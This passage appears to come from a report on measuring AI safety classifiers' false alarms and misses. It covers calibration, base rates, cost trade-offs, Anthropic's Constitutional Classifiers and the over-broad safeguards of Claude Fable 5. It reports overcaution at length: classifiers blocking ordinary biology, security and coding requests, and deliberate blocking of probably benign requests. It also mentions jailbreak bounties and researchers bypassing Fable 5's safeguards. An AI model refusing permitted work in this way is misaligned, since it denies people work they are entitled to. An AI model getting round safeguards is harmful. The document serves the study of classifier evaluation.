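Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* also reports both accuracies for a classifier that looks for concerning conversations about nuclear technology. In a test on synthetic conversations, the classifier caught almost 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Because the harmless conversations were synthetic, this result doesn't establish the false-alarm rate for real users. Measuring that rate would require the fourth step of the procedure.

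For a guard with several stages, the false-alarm limit should apply to the final decision. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a low-compute first classifier that screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a more accurate second classifier. The first can raise more false alarms because its flags don't lead directly to refusals. If it flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage upheld a tenth of those flags, the final false-alarm rate would be 0.5%. Detection also has to be measured across the whole system, because harmful exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second.

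### Small samples, missing scores and rescaled confidence

At low false-alarm rates, the threshold depends on only a few calibration inputs. This table gives the range in which the true false-alarm rate will fall 95% of the time, assuming the calibration inputs are an independent random sample of the traffic.

| Harmless calibration inputs | Budget | Inputs above the threshold | Likely true false-alarm rate |
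|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 2.8% to 9.0% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on only 200 inputs could, by chance, produce more than three times that rate. A target of 0.1% would need about 100,000 inputs for the same relative precision that 10,000 give at 1%. Even with 10,000 WildChat prompts for calibration, Karne's 1% threshold for Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 other prompts from the same collection. That is 28 prompts instead of the expected 20, a difference that chance could explain.

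More calibration data doesn't help if detection changes sharply near the threshold, as it did for SAA. A tester can show this by reporting detection at several nearby false-alarm rates, such as 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

The procedure also requires a score. If a hosted service returns only a yes or a no, the tester can't set its false-alarm rate but can still measure it and set other guards to the same rate, as Mishra and colleagues did with refusals. If neither of two services provides a score, the tester can roughly compare them by adding random flags to the more lenient one. Suppose service A catches 60% of harmful inputs with 4% false alarms, and service B catches 50% with 2%. Flagging a random 2% of the inputs that B passes would raise its false alarms to about 4% and its detection to 51%. A is therefore better for an operator who can accept 4% false alarms, though the comparison doesn't show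 which service would be better at 2%.

Guards that produce scores often come with a default threshold of 0.5, which can give poor results even when the guard is good at ranking harmful text above harmless text. *Safety Reconstructed* measures ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100, and compares it with F1 at a threshold of 0.5. On a set of replies, about half of them harmful, ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 for ranking, where random scores would get about 50. But its F1 was only 26.2, which means it caught between 15% and 18% of the harmful replies, unless it did worse than chance. A lower threshold would have caught far more, which suggests that the default threshold also causes some of ShieldGemma's misses in other tests.

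Temperature scaling, a common way to make a guard's confidence more realistic, won't fix a badly placed threshold of 0.5. It divides the log-odds of each score by a constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. Each score stays on the same side of 0.5, so the guard makes the same decisions. The scores also stay in the same order, so AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate don't change either. To change the decisions, the operator has to move the threshold or add a constant to all the log-odds, as the earlier correction for prevalence does.

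## Weighing the two errors for a particular deployment

A false-alarm budget of 1% or 5% is only a convention. To set a budget that suits a deployment, or to choose between two classifiers, an operator needs to know how common harmful inputs are in the traffic and how serious each kind of error is.

### Prevalence and the base-rate argument

Two models in Hu's Safety-Flag results lean toward opposite errors. Gemma-2-9B flags 27.2% of harmless items and misses 7.5% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flags 5.7% of harmless items and misses 24.9% of harmful ones.

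| Share harmful | Model | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Gemma-2-9B | 136,000 | 37,500 | 77% |
| 50% | gpt-4.1-mini | 28,500 | 124,500 | 93% |
| 5% | Gemma-2-9B | 258,000 | 3,750 | 15% |
| 5% | gpt-4.1-mini | 54,000 | 12,450 | 41% |
| 1% | Gemma-2-9B | 269,000 | 750 | 3% |
| 1% | gpt-4.1-mini | 56,000 | 2,490 | 12% |
| 0.1% | Gemma-2-9B | 272,000 | 75 | 0.3% |
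| 0.1% | gpt-4.1-mini | 57,000 | 249 | 1.3% |

On a half-harmful test set, about a quarter of Gemma's flags are wrong. When only 1% of inputs are harmful, 97% of its flags are wrong, even though the model behaves the same way. Harmless inputs then outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that such software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The same holds for gpt-4.1-mini when 1% of inputs are harmful. Catching every harmful input would raise its precision only from 12% to 15%, while halving its false alarms would raise it to 21%. At that prevalence, even a classifier that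 catches every harmful input needs a false-alarm rate of about 1% for half of its flags to be correct. If one input in 100,000 is harmful, it needs a rate of about 0.001%.

The table probably overstates how many false alarms there would be on everyday traffic. Several of Safety-Flag's sources contain harmless items chosen to look harmful, and Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate was over a hundred times higher on one such set than on everyday requests. If Gemma and gpt-4.1-mini raised a tenth as many false alarms on real traffic, their precision when 1% of inputs are harmful would be 26% and 57%, respectively. An operator should therefore base these estimates on false-alarm rates from a sample of its own traffic.

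The operator also needs to measure prevalence. ActiveFence, which sells moderation tools, reports in *Beyond Precision and Recall* that 5% of the data on the platforms it has assessed is harmful, and about 7% of ToxicChat is toxic. At such levels, the operator can estimate prevalence by labelling a random sample. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are harmful, the true share is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. For something like chemical weapons, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no real case, so the operator has to assume a figure and see how much the decision depends on it.

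### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Hu combines the two errors in a cost formula. Write *p* for prevalence and *λ* (lambda) for the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms:

average cost per input = (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate + *p* × *λ* × miss rate

A *λ* of 10 means that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms. The formula gives a break-even value of *λ* for any two classifiers. At 1% harmful, Gemma catches 1,740 more harmful inputs per million than gpt-4.1-mini does, and raises about 213,000 more false alarms. That is 122 extra false alarms for each extra catch, so Gemma is the better choice only if a miss is worse than 122 false alarms. In general:

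break-even *λ* = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × (difference in false-alarm rates) ÷ (difference in miss rates)

For these two models the last part is 0.215 ÷ 0.174, or about 1.24.

The operator could also run no classifier, which would raise no false alarms but miss every harmful input. So gpt-4.1-mini is worth running only if one miss is worse than the false alarms it raises for each harmful input it catches.

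| Share harmful | No classifier is cheapest if *λ* is below | gpt-4.1-mini is cheapest if *λ* is between | Gemma-2-9B is cheapest if *λ* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.08 and 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.4 and 23 | 23 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 7.5 and 122 | 122 |
| 0.1% | 76 | 76 and 1,234 | 1,234 |

Break-even values scale with the false-alarm rates, so if both models raised a tenth as many false alarms on real traffic, the break-even value of 122 would fall to about 12. For an input guard, *p* should count only the harmful requests that the main model would answer, since a request that the model refuses anyway does no harm when the guard misses it.

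#### Hu's grid

Hu used the formula to find the cheapest model at five levels of prevalence and three miss costs.

| Cost of a miss | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 false alarms | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10 false alarms | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-2-9B |

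Gemma, which has the lowest miss rate of the three, does best only where harm is common and misses are weighted heavily. Hu concludes that OLMo is preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful, but at 5% OLMo does best only in the top row. At 1%, it does best in every row because the grid stops at a miss weight of 10; Qwen2.5-32B would overtake it at about 19.

The grid also leaves out the option of running no classifier, which would do better than OLMo in all five cells where OLMo beats the other models. For example, when 1% of inputs are harmful and a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, OLMo's errors are equivalent to 151 false alarms per 1,000 inputs, compared with 100 for no classifier. On these error rates OLMo is never the best choice, because whenever misses matter enough to justify running it, Qwen2.5-32B does better. The grid can help an operator choose among models, but not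 decide whether to use one at all.

### Where people disagree about the costs

People who prioritize avoiding misses usually have rare, severe harms in mind. ActiveFence separates high-risk harms, such as child exploitation and terrorist content, from high-volume ones, such as spam and misinformation. For spam, a false alarm is about as bad as a miss, but missing an image of child abuse is much worse than flagging a harmless image.

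For catastrophic harms, weighing the two errors can justify blocking nearly everything in a field. Anthropic gives this reason for Fable 5's original biology classifier. Suppose one biology request in a million would give real help to someone building a weapon (an invented rate). Blocking all of them means about a million false alarms per catch. If each false alarm does the equivalent of one dollar of harm to a user, the policy is justified when a miss does more than a million dollars of expected damage. The expected damage from even a small chance of an epidemic is easily more than that.

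The formula treats every miss as equally harmful, which fits determined attackers badly because they can try again. If a classifier misses 5% of disguised attempts, independently each time, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of getting one through. But one answer may be of little use to them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats a weapons project as a chain of steps that must all succeed. It assumes a 95% chance of success at each step with an unguarded model. With the guard in place, the average chance is 77%, based on what the best attacker extracted. Over 50 steps, that difference lowers the chance of finishing by a factor of roughly 100,000. The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, and people in real projects can recover from mistakes. Still, it explains why Anthropic worries less about single misses than about universal jailbreaks,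 which work on nearly every question in a field.

The opposing argument is that false alarms harm the people who lose access, and can also harm outsiders whom the blocked user was protecting. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity rules, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that publishing vulnerabilities responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. A classifier that stops a defender from finding a vulnerability may therefore leave it open to a criminal. Anthropic sees biology as the greatest opportunity for AI to benefit the world, yet in August 2026 it said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. One dollar would be far too low an estimate of the harm from each of those blocks.

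Much of this disagreement is about facts neither side can measure well, such as how many capable attackers are in the traffic and how much a model adds to what they could get elsewhere. A miss does little harm if a search engine or a weaker model would have given the same answer. A research delay does little harm if the scientist can use another tool. An operator can't settle these questions with a benchmark, but it can state how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify its threshold. An operator that runs Gemma instead of gpt-4.1-mini at 1% prevalence is acting as though one miss is worse than 122 false alarms, and should be prepared to defend that figure.

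### Changing what a flag does

An operator can also make each false alarm cheaper instead of making fewer of them.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls being rerouted to a weaker model a far better experience than an outright refusal. If being rerouted is a tenth as bad for a user as being refused, the break-even harm of a miss for Gemma against gpt-4.1-mini falls from 122 refusals to 12, so a stricter classifier becomes easier to justify. This assumes that the weaker model gives a malicious user nothing of value. If it provides half of the harmful help, each catch prevents only half of the harm, and the break-even rises to 24. Rerouting therefore suits harms that require the strongest model. It would do little against a request for a threatening letter, which almost any model can write.

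Requiring a second classifier to confirm each flag reduces false alarms but adds misses. If an operator blocks an input only when both Gemma and gpt-4.1-mini flag it, and their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 1.6% and precision rises to 31% when 1% of inputs are harmful, but the miss rate also rises to 31%. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so the drop in false alarms and the rise in misses would both be smaller. A low threshold for the first stage, as in Anthropic's two-stage guard, limits the extra misses.

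Human reviewers can clear false alarms, but their time is limited. If 1% of inputs are harmful and each flag takes 30 seconds to review, Gemma's flags on a million inputs would take about 2,300 hours and gpt-4.1-mini's about 530. Hu instead tested having people check the items the model is least sure about, whether or not it flagged them. With half of all items sent to reviewers, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. Gemma's fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's was still 25% because its confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes. Few operators could review half of their traffic, and reviewing a smaller share would lower the error rate less.

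The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether users can see the flag. Fable 5 launched with safeguards against its use in developing rival frontier models, and users were not notified when these fired. Anthropic's developer account, as quoted by Willison, explained that visible safeguards must be more robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and so cause very few false positives. After complaints, the company made the safeguards visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A hidden false alarm is worse for the person affected, who gets a poorer answer without knowing why and so can't rephrase, appeal or switch tools. Hidden safeguards may therefore do as much harm overall even if they cause fewer false alarms.

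### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the few deployed guards with published figures for both attack success and refusals on live traffic. They screen Claude's inputs and outputs for content that could help with weapons of mass destruction. The developers write a "constitution", a list of prohibited and permitted kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples for each kind.

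Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype and offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break it. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. The prototype did very well on harmful inputs, but it also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. Later versions kept most of the protection and refused far less.

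| System | Attacks that succeeded | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.5% of a sample of the outsiders' prompts, against 14% without classifiers | about 44% |
| Improved version | fewer than with the prototype, on the same sample | about 1.7% |
| Chemical-weapons version | 4.4% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
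| Successor (2026) | one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of queries |

The attack figures come from different tests, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. Between those two rows, refusals fell by a factor of 25 and attack success also fell. Moving a threshold could not have lowered both. The researchers had retrained the classifiers with changes that included a much longer list of permitted content. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the attackers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype.

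The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. According to Anthropic's summary, the increase isn't statistically significant. The average user would therefore see few extra refusals, though a sample of this size can't establish exactly how few.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long shadow deployment of the successor system, which recorded its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. The first of its two stages passed 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. If every first-stage flag had led to a refusal, it would have refused about 110 times as many. Nearly all queries are harmless, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, even if every refusal was wrong.

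The 0.05% and 0.38% that the paper compares measure different things. The 0.05% is the share of queries refused, while the earlier 0.38% is the increase in refusals across a sample of conversations. The paper also gives a like-for-like rate of 0.073% for its own version of the earlier design, so refusals fell by about a third, rather than the seven eighths that the 0.38% would suggest. The larger gains were in compute use and resistance to attack.

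### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

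Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably benign. It calls this band a safety margin and says that Fable 5's was much larger than any earlier model's. Such a margin follows from treating a miss as much worse than a false alarm. The best policy under Hu's formula is to flag any input whose probability of being harmful exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *λ*). If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the classifier should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and nearly all of those flags may be wrong.

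Complaints began within days:

- The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes a report by Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, that Fable 5 balked at inputs like "Hello". Since the classifiers also read memory and files, the surrounding material may have triggered them.
- Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is without switching models, according to Silicon Canals. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".
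- Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the system had rerouted routine incident response and basic forensic work.
- Developers working in C, C++ and Rust had ordinary tasks rerouted when their files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook", according to it-daily's *False Positives*. That resembles the word shortcuts in prompt-injection detectors, though users' reports can't establish which word caused a flag.

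These reports show that the errors happened, but not at what rate, because people who had no trouble had no reason to write in.

Some of the blocks were also intentional. Anthropic later published four categories of cybersecurity use. It intends to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, until it can better verify who is asking. A blocked tester loses legitimate work, but the block follows Anthropic's policy. Anthropic lists incident response and debugging as benign, so by its account Lee's requests should have gone through.

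#### Why 5% of sessions is not a false-alarm rate

A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and that the rate in the practitioner's own tests was significantly higher. The higher rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, which differs from a false-alarm rate in several ways.

The 5% includes correct flags. If some of those sessions really were attempts at misuse, fewer than 5% contained a false alarm.

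The rate is also measured per session, and a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.26% of requests were flagged. In practice flags probably cluster, since someone working on a virology paper will ask many questions about viruses. If half of the requests in each affected session were flagged, the rate per request would be 2.5%.

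Finally, the rate is an average over all users. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology or security and all of them trigger a classifier, while only 1% of other sessions do (invented figures). The overall rate is then about 4%, so Anthropic's statement would be true even though the model switched in every session about biology or security.

Independent tests show how much the workload matters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the share of tasks that fell back to the older model varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* measures false alarms directly in each subject, using harmless multiple-choice exam questions and comparing the results with Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so any measurement needs a date.

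#### Later adjustments

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could do the same, so by its account this miss gave attackers almost nothing new. The company still trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Among other consequences, the miss left Anthropic without its best product for nearly three weeks. An operator's *λ* can reflect what regulators will tolerate as well as what attackers can do.

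The next changes went in the opposite direction. The August retraining of the biology classifier mainly let through more health questions, educational queries and clinical work. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with further adjustments to its safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). For its later Opus models, Anthropic also considers signals of how trustworthy an account is.

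The cost formula supports using such signals. Harmful requests are presumably rarer among verified biologists than among anonymous users, and a false alarm does more harm to a biologist, so the best threshold for them is less strict. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its trusted access programme for biology, which removes the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers. The programme started with a small number of people at life science organisations, so a student or an independent researcher with the same harmless question may still face the strict classifier.

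### False alarms that fall on a few topics or groups

Overall harmless-input accuracy hides this kind of concentration, just as balanced accuracy hides the direction of errors. Sharma and colleagues measured it for the chemical-weapons version of their classifiers.

| Harmless material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points more refusals |
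| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | 1.5% flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26% flagged |

A chemist who asks advanced questions gets a very different product from the one the first row describes. The researchers found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these exam questions at the same level of protection. This suggests that classifiers flag such questions partly because they don't understand the chemistry well enough to tell which ones are dangerous.

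Suppose 2% of harmless requests come from chemists, and the classifier wrongly blocks 26% of those requests and 0.2% of everyone else's (the 2% and 0.2% figures are invented). Overall harmless-input accuracy is 99.3%, but a chemist who sends 20 requests a day is wrongly blocked about five times a day, while anyone else who sends that many is wrongly blocked about once in 25 days.

The same can happen to people who share an identity or a dialect instead of a profession. Two of Hu's models wrongly flagged the sentence about coming out, but that is only one example, and Hu gives no breakdown by group or dialect. A tester can check for this by writing pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in the group mentioned or the dialect used, then counting the pairs in which the classifier flags only one sentence.

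Real traffic can show whether mistaken blocks are concentrated in particular topics. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the developer can see through Anthropic's API which classifier fired, according to Anthropic's billing guide. A company building on the model can count blocks by classifier and customer type, then read a sample from each group to see how many were mistakes. If 1% of all requests are blocked but 20% of requests from hospital laboratories are, the company can seek trusted access for the laboratories or send their work to another model, without changing the threshold for other customers.
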